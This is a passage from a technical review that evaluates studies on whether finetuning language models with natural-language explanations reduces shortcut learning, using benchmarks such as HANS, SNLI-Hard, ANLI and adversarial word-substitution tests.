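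Other recent work leaves the same gap. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) describes more than 700 finetuned versions of T5-Large and OLMo-7B that give a label and an explanation, but it does not use a planted cue. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* explicitly excludes reasoning models and models trained on step-by-step reasoning. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does confirm that training on explanations can still lower accuracy, and finds that the effect depends on task difficulty.

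Explanation-based finetuning may still be useful for modern reasoning models, even though they already write at length before they answer. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason about what characters in a story believe, using a dataset with a known shortcut. Another language model rated the logical consistency of the reasoning at 4.5 out of 10 before training and 1.0 afterwards. The trained model had learned to reach the answer by the shortcut and wrote hardly any valid reasoning. Unlike a model finetuned on human explanations, it had no examples of good reasoning to imitate.

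## Shortcuts that datasets already contain

Ludan and colleagues could disable their planted cues in the test set, but researchers can't do this with the cues in SNLI because its ordinary test set contains them too. To check whether a model relies on these cues, researchers need test examples where the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. Two groups have used such tests to compare standard finetuning with training on explanations, and their results differ. Ross and colleagues found that explanations helped some models slightly when training data were scarce but often did harm when data were plentiful. Kavumba and colleagues used plenty of data and found large gains on most tests.

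### Tests on which the shortcut fails

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models answer *entailment* whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. On SNLI, this shortcut usually gives the right answer when it applies. According to Gururangan and colleagues, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. Since the three labels are about equally common, roughly 96% of the pairs with complete overlap are entailments.

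McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen generated 30,000 sentence pairs with complete overlap from templates and named the collection HANS. Half of the pairs are entailments and half are not. HANS has three equal parts:

| Part | Shortcut: a premise entails | Pair on which the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
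| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | any complete clause inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

A model that always answers *entailment* scores 50% on HANS overall but 0% on the half where the shortcut fails, so the score on that half is more informative.

The counterfactually edited pairs come from *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). People edited either the premise or the hypothesis of an SNLI pair to change its label. When they edited the premise, the hypothesis stayed the same, so a model that reads only the hypothesis can label at most one of the two versions correctly. After training on 500,000 original pairs, BERT scored 90.4% on original pairs, 74.3% on pairs with an edited hypothesis, and 54.3% on pairs with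 an edited premise.

SNLI-Hard, the part of the SNLI test set that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, targets the same weakness without any new text.

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) showed crowd workers a passage and a label and asked for a hypothesis that would fool a trained model. They did not target a particular cue. They ran three rounds, with a stronger model each time. The resulting dataset, ANLI, has about 163,000 training examples. Its test sets contain only examples that fooled the model and that other people then confirmed.

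ANLI contains artifacts even though it is hard. When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on several NLI datasets including ANLI, it scored 48.9% on round 2 and 44.4% on round 3. A version given only the hypotheses scored 46.3% and 42.8%, well above the 33% expected from guessing.

The last test starts from a statistical definition of an artifact. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the broader view of spurious cues, under which no single word should predict the label. They therefore count any word whose labels deviate significantly from an even split. If a word occurs *n* times and a share *p̂* of those occurrences have a given label, then with three labels

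*z* = (*p̂* − 1/3) / √[(1/3)(2/3)/*n*]

A word's *z* grows with its frequency, so common words that only slightly favor a label can rank high. A word that appears with one label 40% of the time gets a *z* of 1.4 if it occurs 100 times and 14.1 if it occurs 10,000 times. In SNLI, "for" and "to" are the strongest signs of *neutral*. Models learn these associations. When Gardner and colleagues gave a finetuned model a single word as its only input, words with a high *z* raised the predicted probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with a low *z*.

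Ross and colleagues treated every feature with a *z* above 2 as an artifact and found 3,496 of them in SNLI. A test example is "easy" if all its artifacts point to the right label and "hard" if all of them point to wrong ones. Most examples contain both kinds of artifact and fit neither group, which leaves only 76 easy examples and 333 hard ones.

### Small gains with little data

Ross and colleagues trained more than 700 models, with 140 to 774 million parameters, on NLI and commonsense questions. For NLI, they used 1,000 to 100,000 SNLI examples and five random seeds per setting, and put the label before the explanation. The table shows how many points explanations added with 1,000 examples, with standard errors across seeds.

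| Model | Ordinary test | Edited pairs | SNLI-Hard | Hard subset by *z* | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | +0.21 ± 0.18 | +1.04 ± 0.63 | −0.18 ± 0.38 | +1.41 ± 0.46 | +0.96 ± 0.62 |
| BART-large | +1.05 ± 0.21 | +1.75 ± 0.34 | +1.56 ± 0.40 | +2.04 ± 0.91 | +0.44 ± 0.19 |
| GPT2-medium | +1.12 ± 0.66 | +0.80 ± 0.73 | +0.59 ± 1.07 | +3.61 ± 2.16 | +1.42 ± 0.27 |
| T5-large | +0.26 ± 0.21 | +0.62 ± 0.48 | −0.10 ± 0.40 | −0.42 ± 1.11 | −1.13 ± 0.17 |

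BART-large has the clearest gains, but they are small. Its 2.04-point gain on the hard subset is about seven more correct answers out of 333. It also gained a point on the ordinary test, so at most a point of its improvement is specific to examples where the artifacts mislead. The HANS results are not very informative, because all four models scored between 50% and 53% without explanations, about what they would get by always answering *entailment*.

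These gains mostly turned into losses with more training data. On SNLI-Hard and the hard subset, explanations lowered most models' accuracy at the larger training sizes, though BART-large was the main exception. The T5 models did worse on HANS with explanations at every training size, although T5-large's gap between easy and hard examples narrowed with 5,000 or more training examples.

Across all the settings, the effect of explanations on HANS had a correlation of only 0.27 with their effect on the edited pairs, so a model can evidently stop using one shortcut and still use the other.

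The evidence from commonsense questions is weaker. Ross and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten seeds on CommonsenseQA, where each question has five possible answers. With 1,000 training questions, explanations raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points on both the hard subset and the whole test set. Most gains on the hard subset were no larger than their standard errors. With all 7,598 training questions, explanations tended to make the smaller models and both T5 models less robust.

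Ross and colleagues suggest that explanations matter less here because CommonsenseQA has fewer artifacts: 43, compared with 3,496 in SNLI. It may have almost no real ones, since a *z* threshold of 2 lets through about 2% of words that have no real link to the answer, and the highest *z* in CommonsenseQA is only 3.50. In the test set, the supposed artifacts pointed to the right answer in 82 questions and to wrong ones in 372. That is 18% right, close to the 20% expected for a word placed at random among five answers. So the "hard" questions probably aren't hard in the intended sense, and we can't learn much about shortcuts from the commonsense results.

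### Large gains with much more data

Kavumba and colleagues focused on their two largest models, T5-3B and T0. They trained on a third of e-SNLI and a third of ANLI, about 240,000 examples in total, again with the label before the explanation. Each pair of figures below gives accuracy without explanations, then with them.

| Test | T5-3B | T0 |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 91.7% / 95.1% | 91.0% / 91.9% |
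| ANLI, round 1 | 74.9% / 81.8% | 69.6% / 75.6% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 58.9% / 72.5% | 53.7% / 60.6% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 57.9% / 74.8% | 55.0% / 59.9% |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 94.2% / 94.2% | 97.9% / 95.9% |
| HANS, subsequence | 46.3% / 30.3% | 20.5% / 37.9% |
| HANS, constituent | 38.6% / 17.1% | 24.3% / 53.9% |

The ANLI gains are the most impressive, but they may come partly from a cue the experiment introduced. Kavumba and colleagues began the input with "Is this true and why?" when a training example had an explanation and with "Is this true?" when it did not. Every e-SNLI example has an explanation, but Nie and colleagues asked ANLI's writers for one only when a hypothesis had fooled the model, which happened in under a fifth of cases. Within ANLI, the words "and why" therefore marked the examples whose obvious answer is wrong, and the ANLI test sets contain only such examples.

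If Kavumba and colleagues kept "and why" in the test inputs, a model could have learned to avoid the label that looks right at first. Guessing between the other two labels would score about 50%, and the small models' results fit this pattern. With explanations, BART-base scored 53.0%, 50.3% and 54.0% on the three rounds. T5-Small, with 60 million parameters, scored 52.5%, 56.4% and 59.1%. It beat Nie and colleagues' RoBERTa on rounds 2 and 3 despite being smaller and training on a third as much of ANLI, and it did best on round 3, which was hardest for RoBERTa. Rerunning the test without "and why" in the question would show how much of the gain depends on those two words.

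The HANS results need careful interpretation for other reasons too. With explanations, T5-Small scored 0.0% on all three parts, which makes sense only if the figures come from the half of HANS where the shortcut fails. A model can improve on that half by answering *entailment* less often. Kavumba and colleagues don't report results for the other half, so T0 may have improved this way.

T5-3B's losses on HANS may also be smaller than they look. For comparison, Kavumba and colleagues list scores of 94.1%, 46.3% and 38.5% for a RoBERTa model that Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) trained in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. T5-3B's scores without explanations are within 0.1 points of these on all three parts. RoBERTa's scores had standard deviations of 3.5 to 15.2 points between seeds, so a coincidence is unlikely and a copying error seems possible. The direction of the change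 is more reliable, because T5-Large's scores on the last two parts also fell, from 35.6% to 27.6% and from 19.6% to 9.9%, and Ross and colleagues found losses on HANS with both of their T5 models.

T5 may have improved on other tests but not on HANS because the tests involve different kinds of shortcut. To explain why a hypothesis is false or uncertain, a model usually has to refer to the premise, so training on explanations should reduce its reliance on cues in the hypothesis alone. The results on edited pairs are consistent with this. All six of Kavumba and colleagues' models gained more when the premise had been changed than when the hypothesis had (13.4 and 4.6 points for T5-3B), although they also had more room to improve on the changed premises.

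Word overlap is different because an explanation can repeat the shortcut. One output from T0 justifies an entailment by stating that "two women are holding packages" is the same as "two women are holding packages". Training a model to write such sentences does not discourage it from relying on overlap. However, this doesn't explain why explanations raised BART's scores on HANS.

### What a chance score on hypotheses alone means

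Kavumba and colleagues claim that training on explanations stops models from exploiting superficial cues. For their main evidence, they trained T0 on 20,000 e-SNLI examples with the premises removed. T0 reached 63.7% when trained with labels alone, so it had learned cues in the hypotheses. With explanations, it reached 33.1%, which is what guessing would give.

This shows only that T0 failed to learn the cues when it had no premise, and it may still use them when it has one. Without the premise, an explanation such as "an outdoor event is not in his house" is largely unpredictable, and trying to fit it may have disrupted training altogether. The cues were available, since RoBERTa got 71.9% on SNLI from hypotheses alone in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda, 2022). The loss also rewarded T0 for using them, just as in the run without explanations, because the label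 came before the explanation.

Some of the errors may be malformed outputs rather than wrong labels. Kavumba and colleagues' measure probably counts both as mistakes, because T0 scored 0%, far below guessing, when they trained it on explanations made of random words. They do not report how many outputs in the hypothesis-only run contained a valid label.

SNLI-Hard is a more direct test, because the model sees both sentences and the hypothesis is misleading. If explanations had removed the model's reliance on hypothesis cues, accuracy on SNLI-Hard should be close to accuracy on the full test set. With explanations, the gap between the two fell from 8.0 to 7.4 points for T0 and from 7.7 to 5.4 for T5-3B, but stayed at 8.9 for BART-large. Some of the remaining gap may reflect examples that are hard for other reasons, but explanations seem to reduce some models' reliance on the cues without eliminating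 it.

### Why the two studies disagree

Model size cannot be the main reason that Kavumba and colleagues got different results from Ross and colleagues, because both groups tested BART-base, BART-large and T5-Large. On SNLI-Hard, Kavumba and colleagues found that training with explanations raised BART-base's accuracy by 6.2 points, whereas Ross and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy when the training set was larger.

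The training data doesn't explain much either. Kavumba and colleagues also ran experiments on 20,000 e-SNLI examples without ANLI, a number within Ross and colleagues' range, and explanations still raised BART-base's average accuracy on the edited pairs from 61.0% to 79.0%. The output formats differ slightly, since Kavumba and colleagues' models write "yes" or "no" before the label. But explanations raised T0's accuracy on e-SNLI by over three points with or without that step.

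The length of training is a better candidate. Kavumba and colleagues trained for at most three passes through the data. Ross and colleagues allowed up to 50, stopping when validation accuracy no longer improved. They also mixed in label-only copies. Three passes may be too few for a standard model to learn the exceptions to a shortcut. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) finetuned BERT on MultiNLI for 20 passes. The model's accuracy on ordinary examples levelled off after about three passes, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth.

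Some of Kavumba and colleagues' standard models do look poorly trained. They tried five wordings of the input with 20,000 examples and averaged three runs for each. Without explanations, BART-large averaged 59.1% on e-SNLI with one wording and 72.3% with another, compared with 86% to 89% for the rest, so some runs probably failed. Ross and colleagues' BART-large reached 84.6% on the SNLI test set with only 1,000 examples. On the edited pairs, their model scored 71.2%, while the larger training set gave Kavumba and colleagues 69.7% at best. (The two groups may not have used exactly the same edited pairs.)

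Part of the gain that Kavumba and colleagues measured probably comes from explanations making a short training run more effective, not from protection against shortcuts. This can't account for all of it, because T5-3B reached 91.7% on e-SNLI without explanations and still gained 9.0 points on the edited pairs with them. T5 also complicates the comparison because its default version had already been trained on all of SNLI. Ross and colleagues avoided that version for this reason, but Kavumba and colleagues don't mention which one they used.

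### Counterexamples in natural data

When Ludan and colleagues planted a perfect cue in e-SNLI, four times as much data increased the lead of explanation-based finetuning by about ten points. However, more data turned small gains into losses in Ross and colleagues' experiments, which used the natural artifacts in the same dataset.

The likely reason is that natural data contain counterexamples, though none of these researchers tested this. A perfect planted cue has no exceptions however large the training set is, so explanations are the only evidence against it. Natural artifacts have exceptions that a model can learn from with labels alone. At the rates that Gururangan and colleagues report, 1,000 SNLI examples contain about 29 entailments with complete word overlap and one or two counterexamples, while 100,000 examples contain about 130 counterexamples. With that many, explanations add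 less information about the shortcut, but the model still has to learn to write them, which can lower its accuracy.

Several experiments show that standard finetuning learns from such exceptions. Tu and colleagues counted 727 examples in MultiNLI where the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but does not follow from it. They removed more and more of the non-entailment examples, starting with those with the highest word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell until most pretrained models were close to guessing. Removing the same number of examples at random had no such effect. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports that a second round of finetuning on the minority examples improved BERT's accuracy on HANS but slightly lowered it on MultiNLI.

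Le Bras and colleagues' results separate the effect of the number of counterexamples from the effect of their share of the data. They repeatedly trained simple classifiers on parts of SNLI and discarded the examples whose labels these classifiers predicted most reliably, which left 182,000 of 550,000 examples. They then trained RoBERTa-large on labels without explanations and tested it on the half of HANS where the shortcut fails.

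| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 182,000 examples | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| All 550,000 examples | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Filtered 182,000 examples | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Training on all of SNLI without explanations made the model more robust on every part than training on a random third. Training on the filtered third, which presumably has a larger share of counterexamples, worked better still.

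This account has limits. More data also makes weak artifacts more reliable as predictors, since *z* grows with the square root of *n*. A complicated pattern may also have too few exceptions to learn from. Tu and colleagues found 247 counterexamples to a word-order shortcut in a dataset of paired questions, yet RoBERTa-large scored only 39.5% on a test of that shortcut. When Ludan and colleagues planted imperfect cues, which have exceptions, more data increased the lead of explanation-based finetuning in some cases but not others.

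A direct test would combine the two designs by removing the high-overlap counterexamples from e-SNLI, then finetuning with and without explanations on training sets of increasing size. If counterexamples explain the difference, the benefit of explanations on HANS should grow as the filtered training set gets larger and shrink as the unfiltered one does. BART would suit this test better than T5, since explanations seem to hurt T5 on HANS at any size.

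## New domains, unseen wording and adversarial edits

The experiments so far test models on data where a known cue no longer predicts the label. Test data can also differ from training data in ways unrelated to any particular cue, such as unfamiliar words and sentence patterns, a new domain or task, or small edits made to fool the model. Training on explanations has the best record with new domains and tasks, though only in some training formats. The gains against deliberate edits are small or uneven, and training on explanations lowered performance in the one experiment that directly tested new wording.

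### New words and sentence patterns

HANS is suitable for testing models on new wording because all its sentence pairs come from templates. In *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhou and Tan (2021) wrote an explanation template for each of 118 HANS templates. For example, they explain that "the psychologist by the programmers saw the essayist" entails "the psychologist saw the essayist" because "the psychologist by the programmers is still the psychologist".

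The researchers trained their models on four fifths of the templates at a time, with 1 to 16 examples of each, or about 1,500 pairs at most. Four test sets combined familiar or new words with familiar or new templates. One BERT-based model generated an explanation, and a BERT classifier then took it as input together with the original sentences. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the sentences and labels alone.

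The label-only classifier did better on all four test sets. Models already trained on e-SNLI handled new wording better, but label-only training still gave better results.

Accuracy rose sharply when the classifier received the true explanations at test time, so the problem lay in the explanations the first model wrote. When the sentences contained new words, 99% of these explanations mentioned a person or place that appeared in neither sentence. The figure was about 60% after training on e-SNLI. Given a pair about chaplains, a singer and an author, the model wrote about psychologists, strategists and a musician, and ended with "we do not know whether the illustrators helped the writer".

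Invented people can't be the only cause, because they were much rarer with familiar words and label-only training also did better there. The phrase "we do not know" may have done more harm. It occurs only in explanations of non-entailment, so it is a strong cue to the label. Zhou and Tan report that the model wrote it only when the true explanation also contained it, but in three of their printed examples it appears with entailment pairs.

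This is a hard test for explanations because BERT was pretrained to fill gaps in text, not to write, and had to learn to write from very few examples. Every HANS pair has complete word overlap, so overlap didn't predict the label in the training data and the explanations had no such shortcut to correct. The result mainly shows how explain-then-answer fails when the model is weak at explaining.

### New domains and tasks

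The largest study of domain shift is *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*. It trained models on e-SNLI or e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations written by GPT-3, to write the label before the explanation. It then tested them on 19 datasets covering NLI, fact-checking and the detection of false statements in machine-written summaries.

With 128 training examples per label, OLMo-7B reached an average macro F1 of 63.2 after training on e-FEVER and 55.7 after training on e-SNLI. Macro F1 gives every label equal weight, so a model can't score well by always predicting the most common one. The e-FEVER model scored higher in all three groups of tasks, and it led by 6 points on NLI even though NLI is closer to e-SNLI. The gap is probably somewhat inflated, because the e-FEVER model was chosen as the best of many, while the e-SNLI model was the one with the same settings. T5-Large, trained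 on the full datasets, scored 56.9 with e-FEVER and 56.3 with e-SNLI.

These figures cannot show whether explanations help, because the study trained every model to write explanations and had no label-only control. The two training sets also differ in subject, text length and difficulty as well as in their explanations. Explanation quality seems to have mattered little for the labels. An automatic rater gave e-FEVER's explanations a much lower average score than e-SNLI's (0.39 and 0.67), although it was trained on SNLI data and may favour e-SNLI's explanations. Removing poorly rated explanations from the training data improved the models' explanations but hardly changed their labels. One OLMo model gave the explanation "Guns is hard to form a hard hard hard hard" for a claim about the band Guns N' Roses that it had judged correctly.

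Tests of transfer to new domains need a label-only control, because training on labels alone can also transfer. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained models on many classification tasks without reasoning, and performance improved on unseen tasks in adjacent domains.

Shah and colleagues do include a label-only control. They trained Mistral-7B on each of six conversation datasets separately and tested it on the others. For ratings of how natural a reply sounds, explanations lowered the mean squared error in 27 of the 30 pairs of different training and test datasets. (They mention only one exception, but their table contains three.) Explanations reduced the average error more on the other datasets (23%) than on the dataset used for training (15%).

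The same three language models supplied the ratings and explanations for all six datasets, so Mistral may partly have learned how those models tend to rate. But explanations also lowered the error of all six finetuned models, by 21% on average, on 500 conversations that human experts had rated, which is decent evidence that the benefit is real, at least on this narrow task.

In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) tested a larger shift by finetuning Qwen1.5 models on a collection of Chinese language tasks that excluded the test task. The table lists the score after label-only training first, then the score after training with explanations.

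| Task left out of training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.8 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 28.2 / 39.4 | 63.9 / 68.0 | 80.8 / 81.4 |
| Detecting an author's stance | 44.5 / 51.0 | 67.8 / 74.3 | 87.0 / 89.4 |
| Chinese linguistics | 26.9 / 41.1 | 43.5 / 47.1 | 52.4 / 53.2 |
| Reading with common sense | 43.6 / 44.2 | 56.7 / 59.2 | 72.6 / 73.1 |

Explanations raised all twelve scores, but the average gain shrank from 8.1 points for the smallest model to 1.1 for the largest. In the GPT-3 family with planted cues, by contrast, larger models benefited more. Each of the twelve scores comes from a single run, so the gains of about half a point may be noise.

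The training format probably accounts for much of that difference. Shi and colleagues asked for the label and the explanation in separate examples and calculated a separate loss for each, so the long explanations could not outweigh the labels. They chose this format because the usual ones had done worse than labels alone on tasks the models had trained on. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 88.5 on those tasks with labels alone, 84.4 with the label before the explanation and 80.0 with the explanation first. They did not test the two usual formats on unseen tasks, so their results support explanations as a separate training task but not the format that Ludan and colleagues used.

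Two studies from 2026 use long reasoning from a larger model instead of short explanations. In *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026) finetuned Qwen3-8B to sort 200,000 financial headlines into 35 types of event. They conclude that training with reasoning worked less well than label-only training on this task. That conclusion rests largely on measures that score each possible label immediately after the headline, where the reasoning models had never learned to put a label. When the models generated their answers normally, the best reasoning run scored 82.0% and label-only training scored at most 80.7%.

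Neither label-only training nor training with reasoning changed scores on general benchmarks much. The clearest change was on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, where the score was 62.2% before finetuning, at most 62.8% after label-only training and up to 63.9% after training with reasoning. These benchmarks measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, not whether it can sort headlines from an unfamiliar source.

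In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects. They trained models on 20,480 mathematics problems, with either the full reasoning or only the final worked summary, and tested them on other subjects. Qwen3-14B scored 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and 55.1% on programming with the full reasoning, versus 48.3% and 40.3% with summaries alone. The smaller Qwen3-8B gained 3.4 points in science and lost 0.8 in programming.

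The summaries also explain the answers step by step, so this experiment compares long explanations with short ones and has no label-only condition. All three models trained on the longer reasoning followed instructions less well than those trained on summaries. The longer reasoning also weakened resistance to harmful requests more than the summaries did.

Ren and colleagues also found that performance outside mathematics often fell early in training and recovered only after several passes through the data. With the same number of training steps, the model scored 59.9% on the science questions after eight passes over 2,500 problems and 46.8% after one pass over all the problems. Ashkboos and colleagues made only one pass, which may be too few for reasoning to show its full effect.

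### Edits made to fool the model

An adversarial edit is meant to change the model's answer while altering the input as little as possible. *Enhancing adversarial robustness in Natural Language Inference using explanations* (Koulakos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2024) used two automatic tools, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which replace words with close substitutes. In one example, replacing "a young family" with "a young familia" changed a model's answer from *entailment* to *neutral*.

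One experiment compared a BERT classifier that reads the premise and hypothesis with a pipeline in which the classifier reads only a generated explanation. The table shows accuracy on e-SNLI for two versions of the model that writes the explanation.

| Attack | Label-only BERT | Pipeline with BERT-based writer | Pipeline with RoBERTa-based writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 86.7% | 88.0% |
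| TextFooler, premise | 24.9% | 27.8% | 28.7% |
| TextFooler, hypothesis | 10.3% | 13.9% | 16.3% |
| BERT-Attack, premise | 19.3% | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| BERT-Attack, hypothesis | 9.2% | 15.2% | 16.1% |

The RoBERTa version did best, but RoBERTa is a stronger model than BERT and the label-only classifier did not use it, so the BERT version is a fairer comparison. The BERT version beat the label-only classifier by 3.5 points when TextFooler attacked the hypothesis, but trailed it by about as much on unedited data. Its gains under BERT-Attack were around 6 points. Two pipelines with weaker text generators did slightly worse than the label-only classifier when TextFooler attacked the premise.

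None of these models is robust in practice, since attacks on the hypothesis still overturned more than 80% of their correct answers. Part of the gain may also come from the pipeline being harder to attack rather than from better understanding. The attack tools choose which words to replace by measuring changes in the model's confidence, and a small edit that leaves the explanation unchanged gives them no useful signal. Testing the pipeline on the sentences that fooled the label-only classifier, and the classifier on those that fooled the pipeline, would help separate the two possibilities.

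Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, studied a different kind of explanation and a different attack. One part of their model selects words or sentences from the input as the explanation, and another part predicts the answer from that selection alone. The attack adds a distracting sentence to the input, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a favourable beer review. The selecting part can in principle leave that sentence out, whereas a model that writes a free-text explanation still receives the whole input when it answers.

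The table gives scores before and after the attack for a model that reads the whole text and for one of the two excerpt models.

| Task | Whole text | Selected excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 |
| Reading questions (MultiRC) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 |
| Reading questions (SQuAD) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 |
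| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 |

The excerpt model's score fell less than the whole-text model's on four of the five tasks, but partly because it started lower. After the attack it was clearly ahead only on fact-checking and beer reviews, and it was 20 points behind on hotel reviews. The hotel task is about cleanliness, and the selector had apparently learned a shortcut, picking out any word on that subject. When the researchers added a sentence calling a car "clean" or "dirty", it selected the adjective 98.5% of the time, compared with 50% for "old" or "new".

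Chen and colleagues also report that training the selector on excerpts chosen by people made the accuracy drops larger on all three tasks where they tried it. The drop is misleading here too. On SQuAD, it grew from 20.6 to 30.0 points because the human excerpts raised the score on ordinary data by 9.4 points, while the score under attack stayed at 56.5. The other two tasks show the same pattern, with scores under attack changing by about a point or less.

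Inserting random Wikipedia sentences into the training texts and penalising the selector for choosing them worked better. On fact-checking, this raised accuracy under attack from 82.6% to 87.0% without human excerpts and from 81.4% to 86.1% with them, even though the Wikipedia sentences resembled the real text much less than the attacks did. Unlike human excerpts, which show the selector what counts as evidence, the inserted sentences give it practice at rejecting irrelevant text.

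## What the explanation contributes and whether it governs the answer

Finetuning on explanations can make a model rely less on a cue, but accuracy figures alone don't show how. There are at least four possible mechanisms, and more than one may operate at once:

- *Relevance.* The explanation is about the features that matter, so the model has to detect those features in order to write it. This is the effect that Ludan and colleagues were aiming for.
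- *Regularisation.* Having more text to learn keeps the model from overfitting, whatever the text contains. Ross and colleagues tested this idea.
- *Distraction.* The extra text makes the model "forget" the cue, even if the text has nothing to do with the input. Ludan and colleagues suggested this to account for one of their control experiments.
- *Computation.* The model works out the label from the explanation it has just written.

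These mechanisms lead to different predictions:

| Mechanism | If explanations do not fit their inputs | If the label comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | No benefit | Benefit remains |
| Regularisation | Same benefit as with real explanations | Benefit remains |
| Distraction | Some benefit, but only against a cue | Benefit remains |
| Computation | No benefit, possibly harm | Benefit disappears |

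Ross et al. and Kavumba et al. both put the label before the explanation and still found some benefits. The method can therefore work without the model computing the label from the explanation, though the model may do so when the explanation comes first.

### Explanations that do not fit their inputs

Four groups deliberately corrupted the explanations in their training data. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with finetuning on labels alone. The figures for Ross and colleagues are averages over four models, and those for Wadhwa and colleagues are averages over three models on three datasets.

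| Experiment and test | Order | Replacement | Real explanations | Replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ludan and colleagues: CREAK and e-SNLI with a planted cue | Explanation first | Explanation of another example with the same label | +10.25 | +2.85 |
| Ross and colleagues: edited NLI pairs | Label first | Explanation of another example | +1.1 | −2.6 |
| Kavumba and colleagues: ordinary e-SNLI | Label first | Random words | +3.2 | −88.4 |
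| Wadhwa and colleagues: commonsense questions | Label first | Same words in random order | +8.3 | +7.1 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues: commonsense questions | Explanation first | Same words in random order | +5.0 | −32.2 |

The replacements differ in how much of the original explanation they keep. Putting its words in random order keeps the vocabulary. Swapping explanations between examples with the same label keeps whatever depends on the label, so a false claim in CREAK still gets an explanation of why something is false. Ross and colleagues' shuffling seems to remove the connection to the label as well, and replacing the explanation with random words keeps none of its content.

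Ludan and colleagues' experiment is the only one of these with a planted cue. The table gives accuracy for each condition.

| Dataset and cue | Standard finetuning | Real explanations | Swapped explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK, no cue | 84.2% | 85.0% | 86.2% |
| CREAK, sentence length | 60.4% | 80.2% | 67.6% |
| CREAK, present tense | 74.6% | 80.2% | 75.4% |
| CREAK, embedding cluster | 69.2% | 78.6% | 74.8% |
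| e-SNLI, no cue | 91.6% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| e-SNLI, sentence length | 69.8% | 76.2% | 72.2% |
| e-SNLI, present tense | 85.8% | 88.0% | 80.2% |
| e-SNLI, embedding cluster | 70.6% | 88.6% | 77.4% |

Real explanations beat swapped ones with every cue, by 7.4 points on average. Without a cue, swapped explanations did about a point better than real ones on both datasets. Matching the explanation to its input therefore seems to help only when there is a cue to counteract, as the relevance account predicts.

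It is less clear whether swapped explanations help at all. Their effect ranges from −5.6 to +7.2 points, and each figure comes from a single run. The average also depends heavily on the present-tense cue on e-SNLI, for which Ludan and colleagues report two different results for standard finetuning. Using the lower result, 76.0%, would raise the average gain from swapped explanations from 2.85 points to 4.5.

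If the gain from swapped explanations is real, it can't come from information they contain about the inputs they're paired with. Let *x* be the input, *e* the explanation and *s* the cue. The conditional mutual information *I(e; x | s)* measures how much better a model can predict *e* from all of *x* than from *s* alone. When it is large, a model that detects only the cue writes poor explanations, so training pushes it to use the rest of the input. In the skewed training set, the cue determines the label, and swapping makes the explanation random apart from its label. *I(e; x | s)* is therefore zero, and a model that has found the cue can't predict the explanation any better by using the rest of the input. Any remaining benefit must come from regularisation, distraction or chance.

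The same reasoning may explain why explanations did so little to reduce reliance on usernames. Inoffensive SBIC posts all share one explanation, so half of that training set resembles the condition with swapped explanations.

### An average that hides reliance on the cue

The average prediction-feature correlations in Ludan and colleagues' table make swapped explanations look like the best defence. On CREAK, the average is 0.116 with swapped explanations, 0.253 with real ones and 0.572 with standard finetuning. But these averages mix positive and negative values. With swapped explanations, the correlation with the embedding cluster was −0.427 on CREAK and −0.303 on e-SNLI, and a strongly negative correlation also means that the model's answers depend on the cue. Averaging the absolute values changes the ranking:

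| Dataset | Standard finetuning | Real explanations | Swapped explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | 0.572 | 0.253 | 0.401 |
| e-SNLI | 0.426 | 0.192 | 0.336 |

The correlations are probably negative because Ludan and colleagues number the two clusters arbitrarily, and the numbers may have switched between runs. Otherwise, both models learned the opposite of the pattern in their training data, which would be very strange. The accuracies support the size of the correlations but don't show whether they are positive or negative. By the estimate used earlier for sentence length, the drop in accuracy implies that the models followed the cluster on about 31% of test examples in both datasets.

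Swapped explanations also did not reduce the model's reliance on the present-tense cue. The correlation with the cue was slightly higher than with standard finetuning on CREAK (0.319 versus 0.305) and clearly higher on e-SNLI (0.322 versus 0.217). This counts against the distraction account, which Ludan and colleagues left for others to test, because if irrelevant text made a model forget cues in general, reliance on this one should have fallen too.

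### When unrelated text does harm

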